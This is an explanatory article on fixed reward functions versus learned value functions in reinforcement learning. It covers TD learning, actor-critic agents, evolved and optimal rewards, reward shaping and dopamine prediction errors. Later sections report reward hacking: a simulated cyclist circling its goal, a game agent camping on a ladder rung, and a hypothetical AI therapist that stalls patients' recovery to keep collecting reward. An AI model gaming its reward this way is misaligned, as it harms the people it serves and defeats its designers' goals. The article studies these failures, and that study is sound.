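# Fixed reward signals and learned value functions in brain-inspired reinforcement-learning agents

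## What is a reward, what is a value, and how is one learned from the other?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a program or robot learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many of the field's ideas came from psychology, where experimenters had long trained animals with food and punishment, and neuroscientists have since used it to model how parts of the brain may work.

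Many reinforcement-learning agents contain both a fixed reward function and a critic. The reward function scores each event as it happens and does not change as the agent learns; it is called "hardwired" if it is present from the start. The critic learns from these rewards to predict how much reward is still to come. The two are easy to confuse because both output a number that is higher when things are better. According to a leading account, animal brains have the same split, with innate circuits that react to food and pain, and learned predictions of food and pain that guide behaviour in the long stretches when neither is present.

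### Basic terms

An agent is something that perceives and acts, such as a dog in a house. Its situation, or state, is the information it has at a given moment, for example that it is in the hall, it is hungry, and it can hear the tin opener. An action is anything it can choose to do, such as trotting to the kitchen or lying down. A policy is the rule that links situations to actions, and it may involve some chance. "Go to the kitchen when the tin opener sounds" could be part of the dog's policy.

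The reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step. For the dog, it might be positive for a mouthful of food, negative for a stepped-on paw and zero for most of the day. A fixed reward function can still score the same biscuit at 1 when the dog is hungry and 0 when it is full, as long as the rule itself stays the same.

The return is the total of all the rewards from now on, so for the dog it is the whole afternoon's mouthfuls less the trodden paws. Usually the total is discounted, which means that later rewards count for less, much as most people would rather have ten pounds today than ten pounds next year. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With r for reward and t for the time step, the return G is

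G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 on the second step and 0.81 on the third. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and with γ close to 1, distant rewards count too. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when there is no last step. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

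### The value function and the Bellman equation

The value function gives the return that the agent can expect if it starts in a given situation and follows its policy. In symbols, V(s) is the expected value of G(t) when the situation at time t is s. Reward and value can differ in either direction. The hall brings no reward, since it contains no food, but its value is high because the kitchen lies beyond it. Stealing a sausage from the table brings a large immediate reward, but the situation that follows has a low value if it means an afternoon shut in the garden. Value also depends on the policy, so the same hall has a lower value for a dog that usually lies down there instead of continuing to the kitchen.

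The return has a simple structure: it is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards, so G(t) = r(t+1) + γ G(t+1). Taking the expected value of both sides gives the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next situation, and E is the average over the actions the policy might choose and the ways the world might respond. The value of a situation equals the average reward on the next step plus the average discounted value of the next situation. Each situation has its own equation. An agent that knew all the probabilities could solve these equations together, though the computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of situations. Agents seldom know the probabilities, so they estimate the values from experience.

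### The temporal-difference error

The Bellman equation holds exactly for the true values. A critic has only estimates, and with estimates the two sides will usually disagree. After one real step from s to s′ the agent has a reward r in hand and can look up its own estimate for s′, which gives it a sample of the right-hand side. The gap between that sample and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, written δ (delta):

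δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

The critic then moves its estimate for s part of the way towards the sample:

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each value estimate moves in response to the prediction error δ. It is normally well below 1 because the result of a single step may be due to chance. When the estimates match the true values, δ is zero on average and the estimates stop drifting.

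This rule is unusual because it trains a prediction partly on a later prediction, which is called bootstrapping. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (1988) illustrates it with a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The weatherman puts the chance at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional method corrects every day's forecast against the actual weather once Saturday comes, while a TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in. Sutton traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each board position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next one.

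### A corridor, worked through

Suppose the dog walks down a corridor through three places, A, B and C, and then reaches a bowl of food, which gives a reward of 1. No other step gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all the values start at 0. The walk ends at the bowl, so the value of what comes after it is 0.

On the first pass, the steps from A to B and from B to C each give an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The step from C to the food gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. V(C) rises by half of that error, from 0 to 0.5.

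On the second pass, the step out of A still gives an error of 0, because B's value is still 0. The step from B to C now gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, although no food has appeared, so V(B) rises to 0.225. At the food the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so V(C) rises to 0.75.

On the third pass, V(A) changes for the first time, because V(B) is now above zero. The error at A is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, and V(A) becomes about 0.10. At B the error is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, and V(B) becomes 0.45. At C the error is 0.25, and V(C) becomes 0.875.

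| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| in the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent receives the reward only on the step out of C. B's value rises because C's has risen, and A's rises because B's has. The fixed reward is the ground truth here that corrects learned predictions, but it affects the values of A and B only through the predictions for later states.

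The TD error is also a different thing from the reward. Once the values have settled, the dog still gets food worth 1 at the end of each walk, and the error at that moment is 1 − 1 = 0. If someone empties the bowl, the reward is 0 and the error is −1. (Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal an error of this kind.)

Bootstrapping is slow in this example. After three passes, the TD rule had A at 0.10, whereas a method that waited for the end of each walk and then corrected all three places against the actual return would have had it at 0.71. Waiting works well here because every walk in the corridor is the same and the outcome involves no luck. TD learning has the advantage when outcomes are noisy and different routes merge. Someone who has driven home along the same motorway for years and then moves to a new office already has good predictions for the motorway. On the first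 evening, they can correct their guess for the new office as soon as they reach the slip road, and a freak traffic jam later on need not distort it. Sutton argues that most real prediction problems have this structure, and that TD methods then need less memory and make better predictions from the same experience.

Other methods fall in between. The TD errors along a path, suitably discounted, add up exactly to the difference between the actual return and the first prediction. On the first walk down the corridor the errors are 0, 0 and 1, and 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, which is how far V(A) was from the actual return. Sutton used the undiscounted form of this identity to prove that, when predictions are weighted sums of measured features, a TD method can make the same total changes as a conventional method that waits for the outcome. To do so, it must pass each error back to all the earlier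 predictions at full strength. His family of methods, TD(λ), passes each error back with a weight that is multiplied by λ (lambda) for each step into the past. The corridor example uses TD(0), which changes only the latest prediction. With λ = 1, V(A) would have reached 0.405 on the first walk.

TD(0) provably converges on the true values if the policy is fixed, the agent stores a separate value for each situation and keeps visiting every situation, and the learning rate falls in a suitable way. Outside those conditions, bootstrapping can make learning unstable because an error in a later value spreads to earlier ones.

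### Adding an actor

A critic only predicts, and a separate component, the actor, chooses or proposes actions. The TD error that trains the critic can also train the actor. In the simplest version, the actor stores a preference for each action in each situation and picks actions with higher preferences more often. After each step, the preference for the action just taken changes by β δ, where β (beta) is the actor's own learning rate. If the step went better than the critic had predicted, the error is positive and the action becomes more likely, while a negative error makes it less likely.

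Suppose that the dog in the trained corridor reaches B and turns back to A. No reward or punishment follows, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17, so the preference for turning back at B falls. With the reward alone, the actor would get no signal until the end of the walk, and that signal would not show which of its choices had made the difference. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. The same error also slightly lowers the critic's estimate for B, which is correct because B is worth less to a dog that sometimes turns back there.

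*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes the classic early system of this kind, which balanced a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. The system had two parts, each modelled loosely on a neuron. An "associative search element" chose the pushes, and an "adaptive critic element" evaluated how well the system was doing. Barto, Sutton and Anderson divided the possible states into boxes, and in each box the system could only push left or right.

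The only outside feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. A failure usually came after a long series of pushes, most of them harmless. The critic provided feedback between failures by learning a value for each box. Boxes from which the pole soon fell acquired low values, then so did the boxes that led to them, as in the corridor but with a penalty at the end. As an illustration, with γ at 0.95, a push that took the cart from a box valued at −0.8 to one valued at −0.2 would produce an error of about +0.6. The actor could learn from that push at once, without waiting for the pole to fall. The system learned to keep the pole up within seventy trials on average. A table of boxes would not have been practical for a much harder problem, because the number of boxes multiplies with every new quantity to measure. Later critics have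 mostly used neural networks, which estimate values for new situations by generalising from those they have met. The two-part design is now called actor-critic, as in the title of the 1983 paper's retrospective, *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

### Planning with a critic

Some agents also have a world model, a learned component that predicts what will happen after an action. To plan, such an agent runs several possible sequences of n actions through the model, starting from its present situation. It scores each sequence by adding up the discounted rewards the model predicts along the way, plus γⁿ V(s), the critic's discounted estimate for the situation where the sequence stops. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence. A chess player does something similar when she calculates a few moves ahead and judges the resulting position by feel. The critic lets the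 agent stop the calculation early. From A, the dog need only imagine two steps, to C, and multiply C's value of 1 by 0.81. If a side door leads only to a crumb worth 0.3, the dog chooses the corridor. Looking one step ahead would be enough if the critic's values were perfectly accurate for the best possible policy. When they are inaccurate, the agent may choose a plan because the critic overrates its endpoint, and no real reward arrives during planning to correct the mistake.

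### What corrects the critic, and what corrects the reward

Suppose a fault sets V(C) to 5 in the trained corridor. On the next walk, B's value rises from 0.9 to 2.7, because it is updated from C's. But when the dog reaches the food, the error is 1 − 5 = −4, and V(C) drops to 3. On the following walks it drops to 2, then to 1.5, and the values of A and B eventually come back down too. The ordinary update rule uses the reward to correct the critic's mistake, provided that the dog keeps walking to the bowl.

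Now suppose the critic works correctly but the reward function is faulty and gives 1 whenever the bowl rattles, even if the bowl is empty. The critic will learn values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 along the way to an empty bowl. The TD errors will shrink to zero, as before, and nothing the agent computes while learning will reveal the fault. Learning uses the reward to correct the critic but has no way to correct the reward function itself, so any correction must come from outside the learning process. An engineer can rewrite a robot's reward function, and natural selection can alter an animal's over many generations.

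The standard mathematics builds in this asymmetry. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, and the computation of reward is part of it, even when the machinery for that computation is inside the robot's casing or the animal's skull. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could set its own reward would have no task to learn. This setup assumes that the agent is built so that it cannot alter how its reward is computed, which may not be true of a physical agent whose actions can reach the machinery.

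## Why have both, and what goes wrong when they are confused?

A critic without a reward has only its own predictions to learn from. Arthur Samuel's checkers program came close to this. It scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. Samuel reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that after eight or ten hours of machine play the program could play better than the person who wrote it, although nobody had given it the right weights or even their signs.

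The program learned partly by playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. After each move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, it adjusted its own weights to bring its score for the current position closer to the score it got by searching further ahead. The update included no reward for winning, and the program used the same weights to score the positions where the search ended, so it was training its evaluation to agree with its own later evaluations.

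In the TD error, r was 0 on every move and γ was 1, so δ = V(s′) − V(s). If the program gave every position a score of 7, the scores would be perfectly consistent but useless for choosing a move. The error would be zero everywhere, and learning would stop.

Samuel knew of this danger. He gave the piece advantage a large weight that learning could not change, so that the score would tend to change when either side captured a piece. Piece advantage is a good stand-in for winning, since a player with no pieces left has lost. However, the learned terms can cancel the fixed one. Suppose the fixed weight is 10 and another feature rises by one whenever the piece advantage does. A learned weight of −10 on that feature would make the score constant again. Samuel found that long runs of self-play could make the program worse, and he got it improving again by setting its largest learned weight to zero.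 He thought it had been stuck in a local optimum, but it would have looked much the same if the program had drifted towards consistent scores that had little to do with winning.

The usual remedy is to score the end of the game. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, received a reward only when it won, so its critic learned to estimate the probability of winning. A constant score between 0 and 1 would then produce an error at the end of every game. (Samuel's mixture of a fixed term and learned terms has a modern relative in the architecture proposed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which adds a fixed cost to a learned one.)

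### What a designer can write in advance

In checkers, a designer can write a fixed reward in one line: 1 for a win, 0 for anything else. Fixing the value function too, instead of having the agent learn it, would require a correct number for each of roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and those numbers would change whenever the player's policy did.

Natural selection also cannot encode in an animal's genes the details of the particular place where it will live. A dog's genes can build circuits that respond to food in the mouth, but they cannot specify that the kitchen is beyond the hall. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) hypothesise that good rewards should capture what is common to all the environments an agent might be born into, while learned values should capture what is particular to the one it is in.

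An agent cannot easily learn from reward alone, without a critic. The action with the largest immediate reward, such as stealing a sausage, may be worse in the long run, and complete returns are often noisy.

### Simulated creatures with inherited goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a world in which learning shaped how creatures pursued goals set by evolution. The creatures moved around a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. Each had two small neural networks: an action network that chose which way to move, and an evaluation network that output a number for how good its current situation was. A creature inherited the weights of both networks, but only the action network's weights changed during its life.

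At each step the creature compared its evaluations of the current and previous situations. If the evaluation had risen, learning made the last action more likely, and if it had fallen, less likely. Instead of receiving a separate fitness score, creatures reproduced, with mutations, if they ate enough, and died if they starved or met a predator.

The evaluation network has features of both a reward signal and a value function. It scores situations, as a critic does, but learning never changes it. Singh and colleagues say that Ackley and Littman directly evolved a secondary reward function, the kind that animals normally learn. This was possible because the world was simple enough that being near food was good everywhere on the grid. A judgment such as "the hall is good" is true only in certain houses.

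Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with populations that only learned, only evolved, had fixed random weights, or moved at random. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) summarises the results by average time to extinction. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, those that only learned came a close second, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

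The original paper reported no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world with their own settings and ran 4,000 trials for each group, of up to 2,000 steps each.

| Group | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
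|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 347 |
| Fixed weights | 905 | 799 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 92 |

The top two groups rank in the same order as in the original. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, though 2,000 steps gives it little time to work. The top two groups differ by only about 6%, and the choice of learner mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, learning alone reached a mean of 1,149 steps, more than neural networks reached with both learning and evolution.

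These rankings are good evidence that learning helps a population survive, but weaker evidence that inherited goals help, because the learning-only creatures did nearly as well even though selection had not shaped their goals.

Mitchell and Forrest report that early in the runs, the genes for evaluating nearness to food stayed almost the same across the population while the genes for the initial action weights varied, as expected if creatures that lacked the goal of being near food tended to die. Later the pattern reversed. Creatures were now born tending to approach food and no longer had to learn to, and the genes for the goal began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which a species first survives by learning something and later inherits it. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. If the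 interpretation is right, selection maintains an inherited goal only while survival depends on learning from it.

### The best reward for a limited learner

It might seem that evolution should simply make fitness itself the reward. Singh and colleagues tested this idea by searching for the reward function that produces the fittest agent. They call the winner the optimal reward:

r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

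Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from the reward function r throughout its life, F gives the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might encounter. The agent learns only from r and never observes F, just as an animal learns from sweetness and pain without observing how many descendants it will have.

In one experiment, the agent lived in a six-by-six grid with internal walls. One corner held food and another held water, and their positions changed only between lifetimes. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance on each step of becoming thirsty again.

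The agent used Q-learning, a form of TD learning that stores a value for each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues gave it 3,240 different reward functions in turn, with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

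The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row had the most influence. That row includes a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Many reward functions did better than the best one based on fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The simplest kind of reward, a positive number for steps without hunger and zero otherwise, did very badly.

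Given unlimited time, Q-learning finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, and it would learn to value water because drinking leads to eating. But that value has to spread back along the whole route from food to water, as it did in the corridor, and the agent must eat a few times before this can happen. A small penalty for thirst gives the agent a reason to drink from the beginning. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen internal rewards can likewise help a limited engineered agent serve its designer's goals.

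The penalty has to be about the right size, since fitness peaked sharply at 0.04. Some of the other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life but produced lower fitness, because they rewarded avoiding thirst so heavily that the agent neglected food.

Animals seem to have fixed, built-in rewards even for some behavior that is a means to something else, such as exploring. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that evolution built in a reward for exploring because it had contributed to reproductive success. The evidence is against the older theory that curiosity is a learned value, which an animal acquires because exploring has led to food or safety. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful. A learned reward also fades if food stops following it,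 whereas the chance to explore stays appealing without any such pairing. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating.

### Rewarding progress safely

A designer who wants an agent to learn faster may add rewards for useful steps along the way, as evolution seems to have done. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. Suppose the dog in the corridor received the value of its current place as a reward on every step. Standing at C would then bring a reward of 1 per step, and with γ at 0.9, standing there forever would be worth 10. Walking on to the food brings a reward of 1 and ends the walk. The dog should therefore stay at C, just short of the bowl.

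*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a practical example of this problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal, collecting the reward on each approach without ever arriving.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of shaping in 1999. The designer chooses any function Φ (phi) of the situation, called a potential, and adds the discounted change in it to the reward:

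r′ = r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it enters a situation with high potential and pays when it leaves. Over the first two steps of a path through s₀, s₁ and s₂, the discounted bonuses add up to

γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ [ γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] = γ² Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, as do those for every later situation except the last. The last term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, or is zero if the task ends and the designer sets the final potential to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between situations will change the best policy in some environment.

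The best choice of potential is the true value function. With it, the shaped reward in the corridor is 0 for each step towards the food and for eating it, −0.1 for standing still at C, and about −0.17 for turning back at B. The dog then only has to look one step ahead to choose the best action. These shaped rewards are the TD errors of a perfect critic, which is why an actor can learn from a critic's TD errors without having the dog's problem at C.

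The guarantee relies on exact cancellation. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others (2024) on a closely related reward, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one. In theory, this reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in a set of test environments.

### When value gets into the reward

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a reward function includes some of the value itself, instead of the change in value. They call this conflation. A designer wants the agent to maximise r but gives it an estimate r̂ (r-hat). Up to a change of scale and the addition of a constant, the estimate is

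r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. V is the value under the best policy. The agent aims to maximize its long-run average reward per step, without discounting, so V is the total amount by which future rewards from a situation exceed that average.

Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε (epsilon). Success leads to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and the agent can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, because M outweighs the small negative reward at the instrumental goal.

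With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. Its average reward is therefore (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12. The table gives the resulting values, with the common state set to 0, and an estimate with β = 0.15.

| Situation | True reward | Value | Estimate, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
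| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

Under this estimate, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 1.66 per step, while one that always moves on averages (1.66 + 19.83)/17, or 1.26. The agent will therefore stay, even though the estimate looks reasonable and still gives the terminal goal about twelve times as much as the instrumental goal. Its true reward will be −1 on every step, which is the worst average possible in this environment and less than it would get by never leaving the common state.

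With these numbers, the switch happens when β reaches about 0.13. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, it happens at about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the worst result.

The same values are harmless when used as a potential. Staying at the instrumental goal would then earn a bonus of 16.76 − 16.76 = 0, so the agent would still receive −1 per step and have a reason to leave.

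A designer can make this mistake by accident when learning a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, a person chooses between two short clips of behaviour, and the learning algorithm looks for rewards that explain the choices, assuming that the person adds up the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste of vegetables but want to stay healthy. An assistant that treats the choice as a sign that they enjoy vegetables will keep serving them when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

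Marklund and colleagues work out an extreme case in which each clip is a single step, both clips start from the same situation, and the person judges each clip by its reward plus the value of the situation at its end. The reward at the start is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the values of the two end situations. With enough such choices, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which means β is 1. In the three-state example with ε at 1/15, any M above about 1.08 then leads to the worst policy. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

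Conflating reward and value is most dangerous when an environment has both high-reward situations that the agent cannot visit often and high-value situations that it can visit often but that bring a reward well below average. Where the agent can return quickly to the real goal, a little value in the reward may do no harm. The water corner in the hungry-thirsty world comes close to the second kind of situation, since the agent can drink whenever it likes but gains no fitness by it. The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires.

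In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent with a learned reward function played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It kept receiving reward on that rung, whereas finishing the level would have ended both the game and the reward.

One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for longer periods, until the compulsion weakens. A reward function learned from therapists' choices would probably give some reward for the one-minute stage. Because a cured patient stops coming, the system could collect more reward by repeating that stage indefinitely. A responsible provider would notice and correct this fault, but the system might then settle on another intermediate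 stage that also needed correcting.

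## What in the brain plays the parts of reward and learned value?

An agent's reward function and critic can be found in its code, but neuroscientists have to infer what parts of the brain do from when cells fire and from what an animal learns when an experimenter makes them fire. The best evidence concerns the TD error, which is computed from reward and predicted value. If some cells carry a signal that behaves like this error, the brain probably contains signals for both.

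### Juice, a cue and a missing drop

Dopamine is a chemical messenger. Many of the neurons that release it lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of these neurons in macaque monkeys with the TD error. The monkeys received drops of juice, sometimes after a visual cue. According to the review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, the neurons fired faster when juice arrived unexpectedly. When a cue predicted the juice, they responded to the cue and not to the juice. If the expected juice did not come, their firing slowed.

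Each result has a counterpart in the formula δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s). Suppose the juice is worth 1 and comes one step after the cue, and γ is 0.9. Before training, every value is 0. After training, the situation with the cue showing has a value of 1, while the wait between trials has a value close to 0 because the next cue may be far off.

| Event | TD error | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
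| Cue, after training | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | Burst |
| Juice after the cue | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| No juice after the cue | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Dip |

The firing of dopamine neurons doesn't match a signal of either reward itself or value. If they signalled reward, they would fire for every drop of juice, even when it was expected, and if they signalled value, they would keep firing from the cue until the juice arrived.

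*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the neurons in the 1997 experiments behaved this way. Later experiments found the same pattern in other tasks and species, and with other ways of measuring dopamine. The responses match the TD error in size as well as direction. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task for monkeys in which the chance of reward rose towards the end, so that the discounted sum of future rewards was largest in the middle. The monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the TD error throughout.

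### Where the parts might be

In the usual account, each term in the formula corresponds to a part of the brain. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature, detect primary rewards and supply r. The striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, stores the learned values in the strengths of its connections from the cortex. Dopamine neurons combine r with the learned values and send the error back to the striatum, where it adjusts those connections.

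The links between the striatum and the dopamine neurons have good support. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* summarises evidence that dopamine changes the connections from cortex to striatum. In the other direction, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that certain striatal neurons drive dopamine neurons in the way the TD formula requires. The experimenters stimulated the striatal neurons with long trains of pulses, which should act like a value that rises and then stays constant. With no reward and a constant value, the TD error is

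δ = γV − V = −(1 − γ)V

This is slightly negative, and becomes more negative as V grows. With γ at 0.9, it is −0.1 for a value of 1, as when the dog in the corridor stands still at C, and −0.2 for a value of 2. The dopamine response did settle below its baseline, and settled lower when the pulses came faster. A circuit that only detected changes in value would have settled back at baseline.

The source of r is less certain. One good clue is that the dopamine response to a reward depends on the body's needs. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sucrose solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward they had just had their fill of, and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again. A fixed reward function that takes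 hunger as an input would behave like this. But the change came too quickly for a simple critic, which would have needed new experience of the less attractive reward before lowering its value. Dudhabhate and Costa list this among the findings that the basic TD model cannot explain, and say that newer models give the brain several value functions in parallel.

Innate reward and learned value also don't divide neatly by brain region. *Reward prediction-related increases and decreases in tonic neuronal activity* (Okada and Kobayashi, 2013) reports activity related to reward predictions in the pedunculopontine nucleus, part of the brainstem. The brainstem therefore seems to handle some learned information as well as innate rewards.

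### Stimulating dopamine neurons at an expected reward

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether dopamine causes learning, which recordings alone cannot show. They used an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s. If a tone already predicts food and an experimenter then adds a light, the animal learns little about the light, even though food follows it every time. In the TD model, the predicted food produces no error, so the light's value does not rise.

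If dopamine signals the error, a burst of dopamine when the expected food arrives should undo the blocking. Steinberg and colleagues gave rats a gene that made their dopamine neurons respond to light from an optical fibre in the brain. The rats first learned that a sound meant they could get sucrose by putting their heads into a port. Then a visual cue accompanied the sound, followed by the same sucrose. In the main group, a laser activated the dopamine neurons for one second as each delivery of sucrose began. One control group received the same laser pulses but lacked the gene, and another had the gene but received the pulses between trials.

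The experimenters then presented the visual cue alone, without sucrose or laser. On the first trial, the main group spent more time in the port than either control group. The effect faded quickly, and the difference between the groups over all three test trials narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The main group had evidently learned something about a cue that rats would normally have ignored. The stimulation did not seem to make the sucrose itself more attractive, because in a separate test it did not change rats' preference between two flavours.

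A second experiment replaced the sucrose with water, which should produce a negative error and make rats stop coming to the port. Rats that received stimulation along with the water kept coming for much longer than the controls. The next day, without stimulation, they still went to the port sooner after the sound, though they no longer spent more time there. Dudhabhate and Costa cite later work in which briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the opposite effect, as a negative error would. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that monkeys were more attracted to an image followed by both juice and stimulation of dopamine neurons than to one followed by juice alone.

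These experiments show that a burst of dopamine can cause learning, but not what the rats learned. They might have learned that the light was good, which would be a change in the critic, or that sucrose followed it, which would be a change in the world model. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments designed to separate the two. Stimulating dopamine neurons led rats to associate cues with the events that followed, but the cues did not acquire value of their own. Steinberg's result is therefore strong evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal, but weaker evidence that this signal trains a TD critic.

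### More than one kind of error

The 1997 account treats dopamine as a single number sent to the whole striatum. More recent work suggests that different neurons compute different errors.

Will Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons together represent the whole range of possible rewards. An ordinary critic gives the same value, 0.5, to a sure reward of 0.5 and to a coin toss between 0 and 1. Now suppose a critic uses one learning rate, α₊, for positive errors and another, α₋, for negative ones. On the coin toss, its estimate settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

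α₊(1 − V) = α₋V, so V = α₊ / (α₊ + α₋)

The estimate settles at 0.75 if α₊ is three times α₋, and at 0.25 if α₊ is a third of α₋. Critics with different ratios of α₊ to α₋ therefore reach different estimates for the coin toss, but they all reach 0.5 for the sure reward. In recordings from mice given rewards of unpredictable size, dopamine neurons differed in how large a reward had to be to cause a burst instead of a dip. The neurons that reacted more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones needed larger rewards, as the theory predicts.

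Neurons also seem to differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that individual dopamine neurons in mice have different discount rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task is related to its rate in another. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found a related pattern across regions in rats, with the longest time horizons (the least discounting) at the bottom of the striatum and the shortest in its upper, outer part. Values computed at several discount rates can distinguish the size of a reward from its delay. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, a reward of 1 on the second step and a reward of 2 on the third are both worth 0.5. With γ at 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.62, so using both discount factors distinguishes the two rewards.

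A mixture of discount rates would also change how an animal discounts the future. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed that many small TD learners, each with its own γ, can together produce hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest case, a reward k steps away is discounted by the average of γᵏ over all values of γ between 0 and 1. This average is 1/(k + 1), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

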